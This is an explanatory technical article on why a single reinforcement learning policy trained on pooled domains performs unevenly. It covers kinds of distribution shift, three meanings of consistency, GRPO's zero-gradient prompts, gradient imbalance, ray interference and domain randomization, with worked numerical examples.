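# Keeping one reinforcement learning policy consistent across domains with different data distributions

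## Domains, kinds of shift and three meanings of a consistent policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The same mathematics applies to a robot learning to walk and a language model learning to solve math problems.

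Developers usually train a policy under more than one set of conditions. They may run a robot in simulators with different floor friction, or mix algebra, programming and chemistry questions in one training set. Each source of training or test episodes is a domain. The policy must work in every domain, including some that appear only after training, but it often earns high rewards in some domains and low rewards in others, or acts differently in situations that call for the same action. Researchers call a policy without these faults "consistent", but they use the word in at least three senses, and a policy can be consistent in one sense without being consistent in the others.

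### States, observations and return

The standard description of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward rule, and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the total reward from it is the return. Most algorithms count later rewards for less:

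$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t+k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return.

The agent rarely has access to the full state. A robot's camera, for example, records pixels, not the positions and masses of objects. The policy chooses actions from an observation $o$, which the environment generates from the state $s$ with probability $p(o \mid s)$. Two observations can therefore look different even when the underlying state is the same in every way that matters to the task.

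Comparing policies requires a measure of how far one set of action probabilities lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If one policy picks left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another picks each with 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37, and from the second to the first about 0.51. Because the two values differ, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur under $p$.

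### PPO and GRPO

Most methods in this field modify a policy-gradient algorithm, which changes the policy's parameters directly. The advantage $\hat A_t$ of an action is an estimate of how much more return it brings than the policy's average from the same state. The algorithm raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Large updates can wreck a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple brake, and the resulting algorithm, PPO, became a standard baseline. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new parameters $\theta$ divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

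$$\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action's probability has grown by 20 per cent. Because the objective takes the minimum, the clip removes only the incentive to go further; a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip and −0.39 for the version with neither a clip nor a penalty.

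PPO estimates advantages with a second network, which predicts the return from each state. For a language model that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it and introduced group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later used to train a reasoning model. For each prompt the current policy writes $G$ answers, the rollout group. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, often 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not, and its advantage is its standing within the group:

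$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO assigns this value to every token (word fragment) of the answer, applies PPO's clipping, and subtracts a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-gradient prompt uses the computation needed for eight answers without improving the policy.

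This is common. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. For $k$ right answers in a group of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, where the answers are all right or all wrong. A prompt that the model solves with probability $p$ produces a unanimous group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, or 66 per cent for a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate and eight answers. Over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44 per cent for groups of eight. Two well-known variants of GRPO act on the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by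 it, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero and samples more.

In this literature, "group" can mean either the several answers to one prompt or a subset of the prompts, as Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Here, a rollout group is the set of answers to a single prompt. A data group is a subset of the prompts, or of any training data, that an objective treats as one unit, whether someone labelled it beforehand or an algorithm inferred it.

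### What a domain is

Each domain $d$ is a separate decision process that can differ from the others in its starting states $p^d(s_0)$, observation mechanism $p^d(o \mid s)$, dynamics $p^d(s' \mid s, a)$ and rewards $p^d(r \mid s, a, s')$. All domains share the same set of actions. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) give the example of a robot in a grid of rooms that must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The domains differ only in how the keys look. Keys are red in one training domain, green in the other and grey in a test domain that the robot has never encountered.

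*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses the same idea with a single larger process, the contextual Markov decision process. A context $c$, such as a random seed or a list of physical parameters, is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. It determines everything in the episode's decision process except the actions. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the level's seed. The usual protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range. Many studies let only part of the process vary. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) changes properties such as gravity and friction but keeps the reward fixed.

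Language models fit the scheme too. The prompt is the starting state, the dynamics just append each new token to the text, and the checker supplies the reward. Algebra and programming, as domains, therefore have the same dynamics but different prompts and usually different checkers.

$R^d(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in domain $d$. The superscript is necessary because the same policy's expected return may differ greatly between domains, and an average over domains hides those differences.

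### What changes, and when

Papers that report robustness to "distribution shift" have often tested one particular change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possible changes by breaking a single step of interaction into its parts:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o \mid s)\;p(a \mid s,o)\;p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

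Each factor has its own generating mechanism, and a distribution shift occurs when at least one mechanism changes. The state factor counts as a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. The examples below come from the grid world in which Wibowo and colleagues tried out the taxonomy.

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side |
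| Observation mechanism | Agent sees the cells around it | The same view, displaced by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | Actions chosen from exact scores | Actions chosen from rounded scores |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards | −10 for hitting an obstacle, +10 for the target | −1 and +1, with a higher cost per move |

Policy implementation covers changes in how the policy is run, such as lower numerical precision or different hardware. Unlike the other kinds of shift, it belongs to the agent rather than the domain.

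Shifts also differ in when they occur. In the out-of-distribution setting, the change falls between training and deployment, so the policy runs under new conditions after learning has finished. In non-stationarity, the change comes during ongoing interaction, while the agent is still learning. Both can happen, as when a simulator drifts during training and the real machine then differs from every version of it. A full description of a shift names both the component that changes and the timing, because a change in friction at deployment poses a different problem from one halfway through training.

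Under this definition, some changes in the data are not shifts. A policy that improves will visit new states, which changes its data, but no mechanism has changed. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule do not create a shift either, although every step looks different, but replacing the rule does. A real shift can also be invisible at first. Suppose an agent's probability of starting on the left drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and someone mirrors its camera at the same time. Its first observation will be "left" 70 per cent of the time both before and after the change. The change can show up in the data only once the agent moves.

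The labels also depend on what counts as part of the state. Sonar and colleagues treat key colour as a difference in the observation mechanism, whereas Wibowo and colleagues assign an object's fixed colour to the initial state and reserve the observation mechanism for things like camera position. Both choices are coherent, but they put the same experiment in different rows of the table, so two papers that claim robustness to "observation shift" may have tested quite different things.

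### Three meanings of consistency

**Return consistency** means that the policy earns similar returns everywhere. A natural measure is the spread

$$\Delta(\pi) = \max_d R^d(\pi) - \min_d R^d(\pi)$$

which is zero when all returns are equal. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) pursues a goal of this type for language models, with data groups in the place of domains. The measure makes sense only if rewards are on comparable scales. A spread of 5 points means little if one domain pays at most 10 and another at most 1,000.

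**Behavioural consistency** concerns actions. If $o^d(s)$ and $o^{d'}(s)$ are the observations of the same underlying state in two domains, the policy should respond to them with nearly the same probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o^d(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o^{d'}(s))\big)\Big] \approx 0$$

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a divergence of this kind between the actions for an original image and for an altered copy. Because the researchers made the alteration themselves, they know that both images require the same action. When domains differ in dynamics, the right action may differ too. A car should brake earlier on ice than on dry asphalt, so a policy that brakes identically on both is consistent in an undesirable way.

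**Shared optimality** means that one action rule is the best available in every domain at once. In the formulation of Sonar and colleagues, a function $\Phi$ first turns the observation into a summary, and $\pi$ chooses actions from the summary alone. The requirement is

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi}\, R^d(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training domain } d$$

In the key example, a summary that leaves out colour allows such a rule, because the same steps fetch a red key or a green one. Sometimes no shared optimum exists. If the car's observations are identical on ice and asphalt, no single response to them can be best on both.

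When two domains differ only in appearance, behavioural consistency implies similar return. The policy's behaviour in the second domain is equivalent to running another policy in the first, and policies that act almost alike collect almost the same return. Sun and colleagues state a theorem that bounds the difference in return by $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state, with $C = 2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $\varepsilon$ the largest advantage in absolute value. The inequality is too strong as printed. Take an episode with a single choice, where one action leads to a reward of 1 in the next state and the other to nothing, and let $\gamma = 0.5$. Two policies that pick the good action with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 differ in return by 0.05, but the formula allows only 0.022. The standard argument gives a weaker bound, $\varepsilon\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}}/(1-\gamma)$,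 which grows with the square root of the divergence. Policies that act almost alike therefore still collect almost the same return, but a small remaining divergence can reduce return by more than the printed theorem allows.

Consistency has no such link to performance. For example, a robot might start in the middle of a corridor with an exit three steps away at either end. Reaching an exit earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The walls are red in one domain and green in the other.

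| Policy | Return, red | Return, green | Same actions in both? | Best possible in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always walks left | 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Left if red, right if green | 0.81 | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| Always walks left; green exits six steps away | 0.81 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| Waits three steps if red, then left; green exits six steps away | 0.59 | 0.59 | No | No |

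The robot that never moves has perfect behavioural consistency and perfect return consistency, but it is useless. Similarly, the survey of zero-shot generalisation notes that a random policy is likely to have no gap between training and test return, a common score in the field. The robot that picks its exit by wall colour meets the formula for shared optimality as long as $\Phi$ retains the colour, yet it takes opposite actions in the two corridors. When the green corridor is longer, a robot can get equal returns only by wasting time in the red one. A training objective that rewards only equality can push a policy to do this, so a spread in returns needs the worst-domain return, $\min_d R^d(\pi)$, beside it.

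Two other papers use "consistency" for different problems. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to mean that separate training runs of one algorithm on one task produce similar policies. They too note that a constant policy trivially meets this criterion. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, use "cross-domain Bellman consistency" for how well return estimates from one domain fit the rewards and dynamics of another, which may have different kinds of states and actions.

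## Why a policy trained on pooled domains behaves unevenly

Developers usually pool domains by including episodes from all of them in each batch and updating a single policy with PPO or GRPO. The resulting policy often performs unevenly across domains, for four reasons. First, the objective is an average, so a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. Second, the policy may be unable to tell which domain it is in, even when the best action depends on it. Third, some domains supply more learning signal than others. Fourth, the policy generates its own training data, so early differences between domains can grow as training continues.

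Averaging and hidden domains cause uneven behaviour even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Unequal signal and self-generated data affect how training proceeds, and they can leave a policy uneven even when another policy would do well in every domain.

### Gains in one domain can pay for losses in another

Suppose a fraction $w_d$ of the training episodes comes from domain $d$. Training on the pool maximises

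$$J(\pi) = \sum_d w_d\, R^d(\pi), \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

Training on pooled domains maximizes the sum of the domains' returns, weighted by how common each domain is. If two domains are equally common, a change that raises the return by 0.3 in one and lowers it by 0.2 in the other counts as an improvement, however low the second domain's return already was.

Suppose a task has one decision and three actions. Domains A and B look identical to the policy, and a fraction $q$ of the data comes from A.

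| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | $q$ |
| R | 0 | 1 | $1-q$ |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If $q$ exceeds 0.6, L has the highest average return, so training settles on L and the policy earns nothing in B. R has the highest average if $q$ is below 0.4, and S does in between. S maximizes the worst-domain return at every $q$. A policy that picks L, R and S with probabilities $l$, $r$ and $s$ earns $l+0.6s$ in A and $r+0.6s$ in B. These returns add up to $l+r+1.2s$, which is at most 1.2, so the lower one cannot exceed the 0.6 that S earns in both domains.

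The switch from S to L is abrupt. When $q$ rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best average rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the return in B drops from 0.6 to zero. Someone who monitors only the average would see a slight improvement. In practice, $q$ may reflect only how many episodes someone happened to collect in each domain.

Weighting tasks equally does not prevent uneven performance. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that a mean over tasks lets strong gains on some make up for poor results on others. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, on three kinds of puzzle at once: Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (work out who owns what from written clues) and ARC (infer a rule from three examples). Under ordinary GRPO with equal sampling, performance on Zebra and ARC lagged behind Countdown. The average objective allows this outcome,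 but it may not be the only cause, because the puzzles also differ in how much learning signal they supply.

Robot training has the same structure. In domain randomization, the simulator draws new physical parameters $\xi$, such as friction or motor strength, before each episode. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the controller maximises

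$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \xi)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r(s_i,a_i)\Big]\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode under parameters $\xi$. The distribution $\rho$ has the same role as $q$ in the toy problem. A developer who picks a range for the friction coefficient is also deciding how much each kind of floor counts.

### When the policy cannot tell which domain it is in

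A visible domain label removes the conflict in the toy problem, because the policy can then take L in A and R in B and earn 1 in both. The average objective favours this rule whenever both domains appear in the data, so averaging did harm only because the policy could not tell which domain it was in.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give an analysis that separates harmless differences between domains from harmful ones. They start with a contextual bandit, which is a decision problem with one step. The environment draws a context $x$ from $p(x)$, the policy picks an action $a$, and a reward $y$ follows from $p(y \mid x,a)$. The best actions in context $x$ are

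$$\arg\max_a \int y\; p(y \mid x,a)\,dy$$

The context distribution $p(x)$ does not appear in this formula. If two domains differ only in how often each context occurs, they therefore have the same best unrestricted policy (one that can choose a separate action for every context). If the reward for a given context and action differs between them, the best action can differ too, and a policy that is optimal in one domain may be poor in the other.

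Without labels, the toy problem is the harmful kind because the context is the same in A and B but the rewards differ. Adding the label to the context makes it the harmless kind. One reward table then covers both domains, which differ only in how often each label occurs, so $q$ no longer affects the best policy.

This reassurance has two limits. First, as Liao and colleagues note, when a context is rare in the data but common at deployment, the policy has too few examples to learn the right action. Second, a neural network, unlike an unrestricted policy, uses the same parameters for all contexts, so a network that is too small or stops training too early may still favour the common ones.

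Logged data contain a further trap. Suppose that an operator who knew the domain took L in A and R in B, and that someone later deleted the labels. In the pooled log, L always pays 1 and R always pays 1. A learner would conclude that L is worth 1, although L is worth only $q$ to a policy that does not know the domain. Statisticians call the missing label an unmeasured confounder, since it influences both the action and the reward. Liao and colleagues express the difference as

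$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, a] \neq \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone imposes the action instead of just observing it. Robot datasets can go wrong in the same way. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an action that is correct for a heavy payload becomes a wrong label once the dataset omits the payload.

In longer episodes, a policy with memory can identify its domain. If the toy decision repeats $n$ times in the same domain, the policy can try L and switch to R if L gives no reward. It earns $n$ in A and $n-1$ in B, whereas always choosing S earns $0.6n$. With three or more rounds, trying L first earns more than S in both domains. Robots can use the same idea. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes a common recipe in which developers train a policy that takes the hidden physical parameters as an input, then estimate those parameters during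 deployment from the history of observations.

### Few training contexts also hide information

In the toy problem, the agent is uncertain because the label was removed. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that a similar uncertainty arises even when the agent can observe everything, if it trained on a limited number of contexts.

In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters unambiguously. With a fixed set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so maximising training return leads to a policy that relies on the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would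 have been better, even though that strategy was worse in every training zoo.

The map contains the otters' location, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. But the training zoos do not determine how to read every possible map, and many different reading rules fit them equally well. Ghosh and colleagues describe this with a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent does not have access to the full state. Let $D$ be the training evidence and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability, given that evidence, that $M$ is the true environment. At the start of each imagined episode, nature draws an environment $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$ and keeps it fixed. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. They call this the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part reflects a lack of knowledge. The expected return of a policy in it is

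$$J_{\mathrm{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

which equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the prior beliefs behind $P(M \mid D)$ are right.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for this problem may choose actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. For example, when A and B are equally likely, S has the highest expected reward even though L beats it in A and R beats it in B. This difficulty disappears under shared optimality, when a single policy is optimal in all the candidates. A policy that is optimal in most but not all of them can still do badly.

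One test of the argument used a guessing game. The agent must name the piece of clothing in a picture, losing one point for each wrong guess and seeing the same picture until it guesses correctly. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. When that answer was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it indefinitely.

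Suppose an agent has up to 20 guesses to label a picture and loses one point for each wrong guess. The evidence leaves an 80 per cent chance that the picture shows a shirt and a 20 per cent chance that it shows a coat. Always answering "shirt" loses 4 points on average, while trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2. An agent without memory does best to answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the chances. Here it would answer "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, losing about 0.8 points on average. How much randomness helps therefore depends on how unsure the agent should be about the particular picture. A bonus that increases randomness everywhere does not adjust for this, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it can fail badly.

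In the clothing experiment, DQN did worse on new pictures than two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three had the same training performance, so the gap came from how they handled their mistakes. On Maze, a Procgen game, with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP, an algorithm that ties together several policies trained on overlapping sets of levels, avoided the decline. The Maze result is less specific, because ordinary overfitting to the images of 50 levels could also explain part of PPO's decline.

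The argument also applies to a pool that covers its domains unequally. If a policy trains on 200 contexts from one domain and 10 from another, the training data leave far more uncertainty about new contexts in the second domain. The policy's test returns could then differ between the domains even if its training returns are equal.

### Domains supply unequal learning signal

Domains with equal numbers of prompts can still influence the policy unequally, because zero-gradient prompts are more common in some domains than in others. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate $p$, the expected share of zero-gradient prompts is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. The table shows this share for domains in which every prompt has the same success rate. The last column is calculated for the case where half the sampled prompts come from that domain and half from a domain with $p = 0.5$.

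| Success rate | Zero-gradient prompts | Useful prompts per 100 | Share of the useful batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 8 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 34 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 83 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 34 | 25% |

A task with a 5 per cent success rate thus gets half of the prompts but only a quarter of the useful ones. Its useful prompts also tend to have less effect because, by Bay and Yearick's result, each update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.33 when one answer in eight is right and 0.5 when four are. If everything else is equal, this lowers the harder task's share to about a fifth.

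The formula is symmetric, so a nearly solved domain loses as much signal as a nearly hopeless one. The loss matters less in the nearly solved domain, which has little left to gain. A domain's mean success rate can also be misleading. If the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the mean is 0.5, but no prompt provides a training signal.

Very low success rates are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of mathematics training problems. The model produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems.

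DAPO discards zero-gradient prompts and draws replacements to fill the batch, but this does not restore the balance between tasks, because most of the replacements that survive come from the task that already supplied most of the useful prompts. Ramesh and colleagues observed this in their puzzle experiment, where ARC had a far higher rate of zero-gradient prompts than Zebra and made up a smaller share of the batches than its assigned weight. In the calculation above, a developer would have to sample the 5 per cent task about three times as often to equalise the useful prompts. A sampler that fills each task's quota with useful prompts achieves this without a fixed ratio.

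Even among useful prompts, some domains move the policy more than others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with GRPO, sampling all tasks with equal probability. They measured the squared length of each task's gradient, the vector that gives the direction and size of its update. In a mixture of programming, mathematics, number puzzles and financial questions, the squared length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. A gradient with 33 times the squared length is about 5.7 times as long ($\sqrt{33}$), so arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate almost six times as high.

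Tasks with larger gradients did not improve faster. Programming had among the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, for instance from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mathematics mixture. This experiment shows that gradient size is a poor guide to which tasks benefit most from more training. Rewards, advantages and the lengths of prompts and answers did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test whether equalising the gradients would help, and left corrections to future work.

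### The policy's own changes shift its training data

In supervised learning the dataset stays the same while the model improves, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates its own episodes. Its competence in a domain therefore determines what it can learn there next. Suppose training on an easy task lowers the success rate on a hard one from 5 to 2 per cent. The number of useful prompts per 100 then falls from 34 to 15, which makes it harder for the policy to recover.

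Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the mathematics for the smallest possible case. There are two contexts and two actions, and the reward is 1 if the action matches the context. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in each context. The policy has one parameter for each context and a third that both share:

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

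Raising $\theta_3$ helps in the first context and hurts in the second, so the two gradients partly conflict. With $u_k = J_k(1-J_k)$, following the gradient of $J_1 + J_2$ changes performance at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2$$

The squared term measures how much performance in a context improves from its own data, and the product measures the damage done through the shared parameter. The factor $u_k$ is small when $J_k$ is close to 0, because a policy that almost never picks the right action gets almost no reward to learn from.

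Suppose $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$. Then $u_1 = 0.25$ and $u_2 = 0.09$, so $J_1$ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while $J_2$ falls at about 0.006. Training on both contexts initially makes the weaker one worse, and $J_2$ drops to about 0.08 before it starts to rise, once $J_1$ has passed 0.8. When $J_1$ reaches 0.9, $J_2$ is only back to about 0.1 and is rising at a rate below 0.01. Total return then appears to plateau, and the plateau tends to be flatter and longer when the starting values are more unequal.

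The effect occurs only when the contexts share a parameter and the policy generates its own training data. If a teacher supplies the right answers instead, the factor $J(1-J)$ in each context's gradient becomes $1-J$, which is largest where the policy is worst, so $J_2$ rises from the same starting point. The plateaus also disappear if each context has its own parameters, or if uniformly random actions generate the data. With on-policy data and low starting performance, about 20 per cent of simulated runs passed through a point where total performance improved at a rate of $10^{-5}$ or less. Schaul and colleagues caution that plateaus do not appear everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, and the two-context problem cannot show how often they occur in large networks.

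Qu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained it on a mix of 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts and 256 that it solved about 30 per cent of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first than with hard problems alone, but it soon stopped, and the model ended up solving fewer of them. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, whereas a closely related one sped it up slightly. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so the hard problem's smaller share of training cannot explain the difference. This suggests that the shared parameters are responsible. Progress resumed when Qu and colleagues added the opening of a human-written solution to some copies of the hard problems, so that the model sometimes reached a right answer.

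In larger experiments, training narrowed the range of problems that models could solve. Researchers measure this range by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout training, but pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps, and the trained models became less likely to produce correct solutions that the original model had found. On each of four test sets, checkpoints with larger drops in this probability also tended to have larger drops in pass@k.

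Sampling only hard problems is an obvious remedy, and it has its own cost. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, divided a mathematics dataset by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each part. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) These are the pass@128 scores, in per cent, after 512 steps:

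| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on all the problems reduced breadth on all three tests, while training on only the hard ones roughly preserved it. Most of the differences are only a point or two, but the loss of about five points on Minerva is harder to dismiss. When training on the hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, the unevenness reversed direction, as the model kept solving more problems that had been out of its reach but forgot easier ones, and overall pass@128 declined.

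Researchers long disputed whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems at all. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary training and found that a fair number of initially unsolvable ones became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model makes real progress on the hardest ones. All these studies divide a single subject by difficulty, so it is less certain how strong the effect is between subjects, such as mathematics and law.

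### Uniform domain randomization

Robotics researchers had already seen uneven policies in simulators with randomly drawn physics. The simplest way to draw the physics, uniform domain randomization, gives every value in a fixed range the same chance in every episode. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) found that this can produce policies whose performance varies widely across training runs and test conditions.

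One clear case is a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. Policies trained uniformly across the whole range still failed with weak engines, while policies trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range. Uniform training had mostly used landers that were easy to control.

Active Domain Randomization tries to find the useful settings automatically. A set of samplers chooses values for the physical parameters, and the current policy runs both in the resulting simulator and in a standard reference version. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell episodes from the two simulators apart. The samplers get a higher reward when the discriminator correctly identifies episodes from the changed simulator, so they move towards settings where the policy behaves differently than in the reference.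 Another term in their objective keeps the samplers from all choosing the same values. In the lander task, sampling was roughly uniform for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy performed well with them, and then shifted to weak ones.

The method also helped on a simulated arm that pushes a puck. On this task, policies trained uniformly lost good behaviour they had learned earlier, as one would expect if updates from easy and hard settings conflict in a shared network. Mehta and colleagues transferred five policies per method to real robot arms and tested each with 25 goals per setting. The actively trained policies performed as well or better, and their results varied less. Five training runs per method are few for a claim about variance, though the result was similar across several tasks.

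The sampler measures how much a domain differs from the reference, which is an imperfect measure of how useful the domain is for training. Extra training in a difficult domain helps only if the policy can improve there. In Mehta and colleagues' first lander experiments, the range of engine strengths extended down to 6. The samplers concentrated on strengths below about 8, where landing is almost impossible, and training produced degenerate policies until the researchers narrowed the range.

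Later work has paid more attention to the width of the range. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls hand-set uniform ranges brittle because narrow ones give too little variety and wide ones reduce performance at test time. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a policy that controls heating and cooling without observing any of 25 varying building parameters. It reports that a narrow distribution risks overfitting and a broad one risks unstable training. To address this, it adapts the distribution during training, as Mehta and colleagues did.

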